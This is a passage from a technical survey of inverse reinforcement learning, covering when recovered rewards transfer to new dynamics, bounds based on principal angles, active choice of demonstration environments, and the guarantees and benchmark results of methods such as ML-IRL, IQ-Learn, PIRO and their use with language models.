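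The mathematics of random matrices is correct, but the rank condition doesn't guarantee transfer. In the earlier example where a coin toss decides between A and B, every entry of $\mathbf{P}$ is 1/2 and $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank 1, as the condition requires, yet the expert's choices contain no information about the reward. The reward affects behaviour only where different actions lead to different states, and $\mathbf{P}$ doesn't show where they do because it averages over actions.

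The condition can also fail when the reward is unique. Suppose the expert can stay in a starting state, move to A, or move to B, and cannot leave A or B. The dynamics are deterministic and link all three states, so a state-only reward is unique up to a constant. But the rows of $\mathbf{P} - I$ for A and B are zero, so its rank is 1 instead of 2.

The error in the proof comes after the averaging. Zhang and colleagues write the unknown difference between the recovered and true rewards as $b = (\gamma\mathbf{P} - I)f$, where $f$ is a potential. They then solve the equation with $b$ set to zero, but they have not yet proved that $b$ is constant. Cao and colleagues' condition is the one to check here because it compares actions instead of averaging over them.

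They blame the poor results on the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which could still be partly right. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which uses only fresh data, and then planning with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer in mazes and with the ant. Exact planning in a small environment has no such variance, so if a reward fails there, the cause is the reward.

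### Why fitting the expert can't guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate prove that no method of fitting behaviour can guarantee transfer if the reward can be any function of the state, action and next state, whether the expert is optimal or soft-optimal. The rewards that fit always include two that disagree as much as possible about which policies are good in the new environment. This is true whatever the expert does in the original environment and however little the dynamics change.

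Their example is a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads with equal probability to the cell on the right, the one above that, or the one below it. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for landing on either diagonal cell on that side. A second gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 for the action "right". If leftward moves get the opposite rewards and moves directly up or down get zero, the two rewards have the same average for every action. But without the slipperiness, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second, earning 3 per step in each case.

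This example needs a reward that depends on where the agent lands. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorem about dynamics no longer applies if the reward can depend only on the state and action, as it does in most uses of MCE-IRL. State-action rewards can still transfer badly, as the fork shows, but how badly depends on how much the dynamics change.

They prove a similar theorem for changes in the discount factor, and this one does apply to state-action rewards. Suppose the expert can go from a starting state straight to the end or pass through a middle state first. If we raise the reward for entering the middle state by 90 and lower the reward for leaving it by 100, the changes cancel at a discount of 0.9, since $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. At a discount of 0.8, they add 10 to the longer route. Changes of 9,000 and 10,000 would also cancel at 0.9, but at 0.8 they would add 1,000, which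 could outweigh everything else in the reward.

Both theorems are about the worst case, and they show that a good fit guarantees nothing without a restriction on the reward or more environments. A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too. If the true reward depends only on the state and the data determine it up to a constant, the recovered reward can be reused under different dynamics or a different discount as long as every episode has the same length. If episodes can end early in the new environment, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong them, and a negative one encourages it to end them sooner.

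### Similar environments, and second environments

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how different two environments are for reward transfer. In each environment, the changes to a state-action reward that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace, made up of potential shaping averaged over that environment's dynamics. If the two subspaces nearly coincide, a reward change that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment barely affects it in the other. Principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, measure how far apart the subspaces are. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment.

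The endless A-and-B task with a discount of 0.9 has only one other angle. The potential that is 1 in A and −1 in B gives these changes to the reward:

| Dynamics | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| "Switch" fails one time in ten | 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.1 | −1.72 |
| "Stay" and "switch" swapped | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

The angle between the first two rows is 0.3 degrees, so occasional failures hardly affect transfer. The angle between the first and last rows is 84 degrees, so a swap is close to the worst possible change.

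For one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in the new environment is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle, and $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed rewards. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus and the environment. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. It is therefore reasonable to use a reward recovered from a single environment in similar environments, but in different ones it can stay wrong however much data there is.

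Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that two environments determine a state-action reward up to a constant if their subspaces share only the constants. The original and swapped A-and-B tasks satisfy this condition. After the swap, an expert who likes being in A would choose whichever action now leads there, while under the log-policy reward the expert would keep pressing the same buttons, so the expert's behaviour shows which reward is right.

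The condition assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of what can go wrong without it. The experts earn 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. Their actions have no effect in one environment and a tiny effect in the other, which is enough to meet the condition. But a reward with the opposite sign explains both experts almost perfectly, because their actions made so little difference. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, the opposite reward makes it leave 64% of the time, compared with 34% under the true reward.

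They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with the second-smallest principal angle, $\theta_2$. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

$\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is 0.45 at 84 degrees and about 60,000 times smaller at 0.3 degrees. Other things being equal, the fit at 0.3 degrees would have to be 60,000 times more accurate to give the same guarantee. Observing the expert in a very different environment is therefore far more useful than observing them in a slight variation of the same one.

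The bound is useful for comparing environments but far too loose to predict a loss. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, it contains a factor of $2^{12} e^{20}$, or about two trillion. This factor grows exponentially as the expert becomes more consistent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case and leave open the question of when better constants are possible.

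In one experiment, two experts with the same reward moved through a grid where a north wind affected one and an east wind affected the other. The reward recovered from between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert was tested in a grid with a south wind and in one with no wind but with the actions shifted round. Stronger wind increased the angle between the two training environments and, as the theory predicts, improved both the recovered reward and its transfer.

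### Estimating both environments together

The usual way to transfer a reward is to fit it in the old environment (the source) and then plan with it in the new one (the target). Hao and colleagues study the case where the transition probabilities have to be estimated in both. In the two-step method, any error left over from fitting the source goes directly into the target's reward. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together. The fit in the source can then adjust to the target, which cancels the leading effect of the leftover error, though errors in the estimated transitions remain.

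The methods were compared on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount and temperature. The data comprised 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest of the three target temperatures tested, joint estimation cut the mean squared error of the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy's regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

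A variant that ran the two-step method and then learned a joint correction also had a regret of 0.168, but its reward had an error of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for full joint estimation and 5.6 for the two-step method. So a reward's average error can be a poor guide to how well it transfers. A better test is to plan with the reward in the target environment and see what the agent does.

Joint estimation has little benefit in a small environment with known transitions, because the fit can run until the leftover error is negligible, and planning in two steps then gives the same answer. Hao and colleagues also fix the reward by choosing an anchor, which in the experiment was giving no treatment. Their method reduces errors in estimating the anchored reward, but if the anchor is wrong, it will transfer the wrong reward more precisely.

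### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues compared ways of collecting demonstrations for transfer. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions. A learner saw 100 demonstrations in total across ten training environments, then acted in 1,000 new environments, all with the same reward. The reward could depend on both the state and the action, so the guarantee for state-only rewards didn't apply.

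Some learners saw all their demonstrations in one of the ten environments. Others cycled through all ten or chose the next environment themselves. The active learner chooses using the curvature of the dual loss. It adds up the curvature from all the demonstrations so far, works out how much each available environment would add in the directions that are still poorly determined, and picks the one that would add the most. The full method first cycles through the environments for a third of the budget, so that its reward estimate is good enough to guide this choice.

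The table shows the worst loss over the unseen environments, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, every pair of training environments differed substantially. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
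| Active selection after cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL cycling through ten environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Robust imitation (one policy for all) | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, the number of environments mattered most. A set of 100 demonstrations gave a loss almost six times smaller when they came from ten environments instead of one, and choosing the environments actively added little. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling through the environments wasted demonstrations on near-duplicate environments and did barely better than cloning. Active selection gave a loss about a third lower than cycling did.

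Behavioural cloning beat IRL from a single environment in both columns. This contradicts the usual argument for recovering a reward, which is that a reward transfers and a policy doesn't. A partly arbitrary reward can lead a planner to pursue goals the expert never had, whereas a clone only repeats actions that used to work. The entropy bonus in the loss may also have helped the clone, because its randomness earns that bonus in every environment, even where its actions are poor.

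The table also shows IRL ahead of GAIL, but GAIL wasn't designed to produce a reusable reward. Villin and colleagues didn't test AIRL.

Villin and colleagues also prove that the active learner's loss has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias from directions of the reward that none of the training environments can determine, and more demonstrations in those environments will not reduce it. This bias is largest when IRL uses only one environment.

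In another test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three rewarded goals. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the cells within reach all have the same reward.

### Deciding whether to reuse a reward

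In a small environment with known dynamics, one can check whether a reward will transfer before using it:

1. Write down the new transition table, and note any change in the discount, the deadline or the way episodes end. The expert must still have the same preferences, which no calculation can check.
2. Find the null directions of the old environment with the curvature test, and put them in the columns of a matrix $N$. Include every feature that the true reward might plausibly depend on, since leaving one out hides the ambiguity without removing it.
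3. Run the same test in the new environment, under the uniform policy, to get its curvature matrix $H_{\text{new}}$, and compute $N^\top H_{\text{new}} N$. If the result is zero, all the rewards that fit the expert perfectly give the same policy in the new environment.
4. If it isn't zero, look for outside evidence that settles the direction in question, such as a known cost for an action or a good reason to think that the reward depends only on the state. Otherwise, collect demonstrations in another environment. Villin and colleagues' rule can rank the candidates before anyone collects data, if one computes all the curvatures at zero weights.
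5. Refit the reward to resampled demonstrations, plan with each version in the new environment, and compare the plans. If they disagree about something important, the data are too few for this use.
6. Clone the expert as well, and evaluate the clone in the new environment under each version of the reward. If planning with the reward isn't clearly better, there is little reason to take the risk.

Suppose the features at the fork are "went left", "went right", "at the goal" and "at the empty place". Before the swap, moving one unit of reward from the goal to the action "left" is a null direction, because left always led to the goal. After the swap, the same change adds 1 to the return for going left and subtracts 1 from the return for going right. The direction's curvature under the uniform policy is 1, so step 3 gives a warning. If the only features are the two places, the only null direction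 adds the same constant to both, and it remains null after the swap.

The six-cell grid passes step 3 when the fence goes up between A and B. The only null direction raises the rewards for mud, the goal and plain ground by the same amount, and every walk still has six steps, so this change adds the same amount to every walk's return. The fitted weights were −13.7 for mud, 4.7 for the goal and 0 for plain ground. Crossing the mud returns $-13.7 + 4 \times 4.7 = 5.1$ and staying at home returns 0, so an agent with this reward crosses, as the expert would.

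Step 5 is less reassuring because only one of the ten walks went through the mud, and a resample of ten leaves it out 35% of the time. Without that walk, the mud weight can fall without limit, and an agent that plans with the resulting weights stays at home. More walks in the original grid would help if the expert sometimes slips into the mud, but watching the expert once or twice with the fence in place would be quicker.

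## When the environment is too large for tables

The transition table for the six cells has 180 entries. As problems grow, this table is the first part of the method to become impractical. A robot whose state consists of ten measurements, each with 100 possible values, has $10^{20}$ states, which is too many to write down a transition table. We can still estimate the gradient of the dual loss by running the soft-optimal policy and averaging the features along its trajectories. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

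In a large environment, the inner problem also can't be solved exactly. Soft value iteration has to visit every state, so one has to use reinforcement learning instead, which finds only an approximately soft-optimal policy. The gradient is then based on the wrong policy, and collecting more trajectories from that policy doesn't fix the error.

Convexity is usually the last of the three to be lost. The dual loss stays convex in an environment of any size if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But joint angles and camera images rarely make good features by themselves, so most people use a neural network for the reward, which makes the problem non-convex. Non-adversarial methods differ in which of the three they give up.

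### Neural rewards with exact planning

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network to compute each state's reward from its features, giving up only convexity. Each update plans with a known transition table, computes how often the policy visits each state, and backpropagates the difference between those frequencies and the expert's through the network. The network in the Cliffworld tutorial works the same way. The paper builds on Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 path formula, but its planning step takes an ordinary average over next states, so it uses the causal model.

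The tests used grids of 32 by 32 cells and demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one test, each cell was randomly red or blue, and its features were the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A linear reward can't express this rule because, with equal weights, it can only rise or fall steadily with the number of blue cells. The network learned the rule and outperformed both a linear reward and a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards. In an easier test, where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well.

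Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried the learned rewards on new random maps. The maps had new colours but the same rules of movement, so the experiment tested whether the network had learned what the colours meant, but not whether the rewards transferred to new dynamics.

The gradient is exact, so small enough steps reduce the loss, but training can still converge to a poor stationary point. The method returns a separate reward that can be used to plan again.

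### One policy step, then one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, gave up the table and the exact inner solution. Their method, ML-IRL, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of those values.
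3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters along the difference between the two trajectories' discounted totals of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$.

The last step is a noisy version of the usual gradient. Despite the method's name, when data is finite and the dynamics are random, this step follows the gradient of the dual loss rather than that of the likelihood of the recorded actions.

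The policy always lags behind the reward, which caused the oscillation in the earlier A-and-B example. ML-IRL controls the lag by changing the reward slowly. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the Q-values at update $k$, compared with those of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L_q\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_q$ measures how strongly the optimal Q-values respond to the parameters. Each policy step shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward step adds a new one. If no reward step is longer than $\delta$, the error settles at or below $2L_q\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

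A full policy step is also much larger than the updates in that example, which go only a tenth of the way. If the policy in the two-decision A-and-B task starts uniform, one policy step solves the planning problem exactly. With exact averages, ML-IRL then follows the same path as MCE-IRL.

For a run of $K$ updates, the theorem sets the reward's step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The average policy error and the average squared gradient then both shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving them takes four times as many updates. For a neural reward, this guarantees only an approximate stationary point. For a linear reward, the problem is still convex, so the method approaches the global optimum. The theorem assumes exact Q-values for the current policy, a reward that changes smoothly with its parameters, and an environment where the influence of the starting state fades over time. In practice,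 Zeng and colleagues replace the first two steps with a few updates of soft actor-critic.

ML-IRL was tested on five simulated walking and running robots, with one demonstration per robot and six random seeds. On the four-legged "ant", the expert scored 5,926. ML-IRL scored 4,984 with a state-action reward and 4,675 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,154. The comparison omits AIRL because it performed poorly even after much tuning.

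They also repeated Fu and colleagues' transfer test, in which the ant loses the use of two legs. Training with ML-IRL's state-only reward gave a score of 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, another non-adversarial method with a state-only reward, 130 for AIRL, and 320 for the true reward. This is decent evidence that ML-IRL recovers a reusable reward, although its score was less than 60% of the true reward's.

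### Folding the reward into a soft Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid alternating between a reward and a policy by learning only a soft Q-function. Any $Q$ determines a policy, $\pi_Q = \exp(Q - V)$, as in soft value iteration. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation also gives the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The policy is always soft-optimal for this reward, so there is no inner problem left to solve. One common version of IQ-Learn minimises the dual loss plus a penalty on the squared reward, with weight $c$:

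$$V(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_Q(s_t,a_t) - c\,r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\big)\Big].$$

Garg and colleagues prove that this problem is convex in $Q$, but that doesn't make it convex in the weights of a neural network that represents $Q$. If the actions are continuous, computing $V$ exactly also becomes impractical, so they train a separate policy network, and the inner solution is approximate again.

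Without the penalty, the values would cancel along each demonstration, and an unrestricted $Q$ would produce a behavioural clone.

The penalty also determines which reward the method returns. Take the endless A-and-B task again, with an expert who starts in B and a true reward that depends only on the state. With unlimited data and a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn picks the reward with the smallest average square over the expert's visits, among all those that fit:

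| | Stay in A | Switch from A to B | Stay in B | Switch from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| IQ-Learn's reward | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.82 | −0.17 |

If someone swaps the effects of "stay" and "switch", an agent with the true reward still chooses the action that leads to A 75% of the time. This falls to 45% with IQ-Learn's reward and 25% with the log-policy reward.

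Garg and colleagues report a high correlation between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true rewards on standard benchmarks. The two rewards in the table also have a correlation of 0.64 over the expert's visits, so a good correlation doesn't ensure that a reward will transfer. In Zeng and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, IQ-Learn's reward scored −1. IQ-Learn is therefore mainly a way to get a policy.

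On continuous tasks, the IQ-Learn team found that training was more stable if they also penalised the squared reward on the policy's own visits. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, point out that the penalty then depends on the policy, so $\pi_Q$ is no longer the best response. They correct for this with an additional value function. They also show that, with equal weight on both sets of visits, the best reward against a given policy is

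$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d_E(s,a) - d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are how often the expert and the policy visit the pair. With $c = 1$, a pair that the expert visits three times as often gets a reward of 0.5, and no reward can leave the range from −1 to 1. This prevents the exploding values that can destabilise IQ-Learn. But if the policy matches the expert exactly, the reward is zero everywhere, so any reward that remains comes from the mismatch that the entropy bonus causes. That makes LS-IQ another method to use for its policy.

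The fast-rate guarantee that Zhou and colleagues proved for a similar penalty doesn't carry over to LS-IQ, which lacks their exploration bonuses.

### Trust-region reward updates

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, wanted a guarantee that every reward update improves the fit. They start from the likelihood $\ell(\theta) = -L(\theta)$, the negative of the dual loss, and an approximation $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ that keeps the policy fixed while the reward changes. If $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, they prove that

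$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\epsilon,$$

with equality at the old reward. Their theoretical method, TRRO, plans exactly for the current reward, moves to the reward that maximises the right-hand side, and repeats. The likelihood can therefore never fall.

The guarantee is correct, but it never lets the reward change, because the bound always peaks at the old reward. Chen and colleagues mention only that this may happen. A policy makes a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ visits, so changing rewards by at most $\epsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so the penalty always exceeds the gain. For the pole-balancing task CartPole with a discount of 0.9, the gain is at most $20\epsilon$ and the penalty is about $111{,}000\epsilon$. In trust region policy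 optimisation, which inspired TRRO, the penalty grows with the square of a small change, so small steps are still worthwhile.

They also argue that ordinary gradient steps can't guarantee improvement at every update, but Zeng and colleagues' results imply otherwise. Under Zeng and colleagues' assumptions, the gradient of the likelihood changes at a bounded rate, so small enough exact gradient steps always improve the fit until they reach a stationary point.

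The practical algorithm, PIRO, drops the guarantee. It replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient, which rises when the reward changes more than a target amount and falls when it changes less. PIRO measures the change on sampled state-action pairs and trains the policy with soft actor-critic. On CartPole, the return was 313.6 with the adjustable coefficient and 19.1 with the theoretical constant.

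Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve baselines on nine tasks, averaging the results over five runs. The baselines were behavioural cloning, six adversarial methods (GAIL, AIRL, moment matching, FILTER, HyPE and DAC) and five non-adversarial ones (ML-IRL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL, CSIL and P²IL). Three of the twelve couldn't run on some tasks. Each task had one demonstration, except the one where a robot hand turns a pen, which had ten.

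| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | GAIL | AIRL | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 997 | 991 | ML-IRL |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 508 | 281 | ML-IRL |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 4,158 | 73 | ML-IRL |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 3,536 | 14 | GAIL |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 1,299 | 2,251 | ML-IRL |
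| Ant in small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | HyPE (11.9) |
| Ant in medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | IQ-Learn, moment matching |
| Ant in large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.4 | AIRL |
| Hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −9 | −594 | Cloning (44) |

PIRO scored best on every task except the hopper, and by a wide margin in the mazes. But some of the baselines look badly tuned. f-IRL scored 980 on the ant and 470 on the humanoid here, compared with 4,572 and 5,244 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, which also used one demonstration. Chen and colleagues kept the original settings but standardised the batch sizes and training length, which may have hurt some methods.

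It's also unclear how much the trust region contributed. For these nine tasks, the paper lists one reward step per round. The penalty measures how far the reward has moved since the start of the round. That distance is still zero when the single step begins, so the penalty has no effect on the step. As described, PIRO's reward update here is the same as ML-IRL's, and its higher scores may come from other details of training.

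PIRO does return a separate reward, but there is little evidence about its quality. On a 7-by-7 grid where the true reward was minus the distance to the goal, a map of the recovered reward looked much like a map of the true one. Chen and colleagues don't measure the error or compare the result with exact MCE-IRL, which could easily solve a grid of 49 cells. They tested transfer by adding wind to a simulated moon lander. They show pictures of individual landings, mostly successes with some failures, but give no scores.

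In a test on real data, PIRO modelled the behaviour of meerkats in a zoo from twenty 12-minute videos. It matched how often the animals visited each part of the enclosure more closely than the baselines did, though AIRL and IQ-Learn also had low errors. The model had ten zones, 25 actions and counts of nearby animals, so tables might have been enough.

### Learning from the demonstrations alone

In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) separate the reward from the learner's policy. They use the demonstrations to estimate the discounted total of each feature that the expert can expect to encounter after each state-action pair. These totals form a vector called the pair's successor representation, and the vector's magnitude is the reward. They also train the network to give lower values to slightly altered copies of the demonstrated states and actions, because networks tend to overestimate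 the value of unfamiliar inputs.

Training is stable because the reward doesn't change with the learner's policy. But the method doesn't check whether an agent that plans with this reward would behave like the expert. The reward also depends on what the expert did next in the original environment, so there is little reason to expect it to work under other dynamics. Azad and colleagues recommend it mainly for offline training, where the learner stays close to the recorded behaviour.

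### Crowds

In other large problems, the difficulty is the number of people. A driver's best route depends on where all the other drivers are, and modelling each of them separately would be infeasible. A mean-field game replaces the others with a distribution $\mu$ over states. In equilibrium, each person responds well to $\mu$, and their combined behaviour keeps $\mu$ unchanged.

If one knows the experts' distribution $\mu_E$, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP for one person. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, choose the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the experts' features and leaves $\mu_E$ unchanged. For linear rewards, the solution has the form

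$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(w \cdot \phi(x,a) + \sum_{z} P(z \mid x,a)\,\lambda(z)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ contains the multipliers for keeping the crowd unchanged. These multipliers take the place of the next state's value, so one can minimise a single convex function of $w$ and $\lambda$ without any inner planning. Alkır and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step size works.

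The constraint on the crowd prevents the data from determining the weight of any feature that depends only on the state. All policies that satisfy the constraint visit a given state equally often, so they match such a feature automatically, whatever its weight.

For richer rewards, they use kernels, which measure how similar two situations are, and return to the soft Bellman equation. They optimise the long-run average reward, so there is no discount to make value iteration converge. Instead, they subtract the part of the transition probabilities that all states and actions share. For example, if every action in every state leads to a particular cell at least 10% of the time, subtracting that 10% leaves a total probability of 0.9, which acts like a discount of 0.9. The resulting algorithm is guaranteed to converge, and in examples about malware and consumer choice it recovered policies close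 to the experts'.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* tests a similar method, with discounting, on a traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse depending on where they are. The kernel reward reduced policy error more than tenfold compared with a linear reward of similar size.

Both papers assume perfect knowledge of $\mu_E$, and their methods return a separate reward. But the demonstrations come from only one crowd, so if a new road changes where everyone drives, predictions about the new crowd depend on how the chosen features or kernel extrapolate.

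### Language models

When a language model generates text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known and deterministic, but there are far too many possible texts for a table. The usual way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that raises the probability of each token in the expert's text.

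*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting, fine-tuning is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective. The cancellation that turned unpenalised IQ-Learn into cloning also works in reverse, so the network's logits act as soft Q-values. If the expert is soft-optimal, a token's log-probability is the task reward plus potential shaping, as in any deterministic environment. *Beyond Imitation* rewards each token with its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, relative to a baseline, and continues training with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm.

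This is the log-policy reward again. It depends on the dynamics, but that matters less here because appending a token always works the same way. With the full entropy bonus, however, the best policy for this reward is the fine-tuned model itself, so improving on that model requires changing the objective, for example by subtracting the baseline or leaving out the bonus.

Adversarial training can provide a separate reward for text. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to score the steps of an argument, and its method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Using the scores to choose among 16 answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. But training was sensitive to how often the network gave a score. One model answered 85.8% of school mathematics problems correctly when the network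 scored only the last token, 38.4% when it scored every token, and 70.1% with fine-tuning.

### The methods compared

The guarantees below assume that the relevant paper's conditions hold. The first row is the tabular method with a linear reward.

| Method | Needs | Inner problem | Convergence guarantee | Reusable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MCE-IRL | Transition table | Exact | Global minimum of the dual loss | Yes, apart from null directions |
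| Deep maximum entropy IRL | Transition table | Exact | Stationary point at best | Yes |
| ML-IRL | Samples | One policy step per reward step | Stationary point; global optimum if linear | Yes; partial success under new dynamics |
| IQ-Learn | Samples | Exact for discrete actions | Convex in $Q$, but not in network weights | Mainly a policy |
| LS-IQ | Samples | Approximate | Bounds on the reward, but no convergence | Mainly a policy |
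| TRRO | Exact planner | Exact | Fit never worsens, but reward never moves | No |
| PIRO | Samples | Approximate | None | Yes; no scores for transfer |
| SR-Reward | Demonstrations only | None | None | Only near the demonstrations |
| Mean-field, linear | Dynamics and crowd | None | Global optimum | Yes, for the observed crowd |
| Mean-field, kernel | Dynamics and crowd | Exact | Stationary point | Yes, for the observed crowd |
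| Fine-tuning as IQ-Learn | Demonstrations; known dynamics | Exact | None for network weights | Token scores that repeat the policy |
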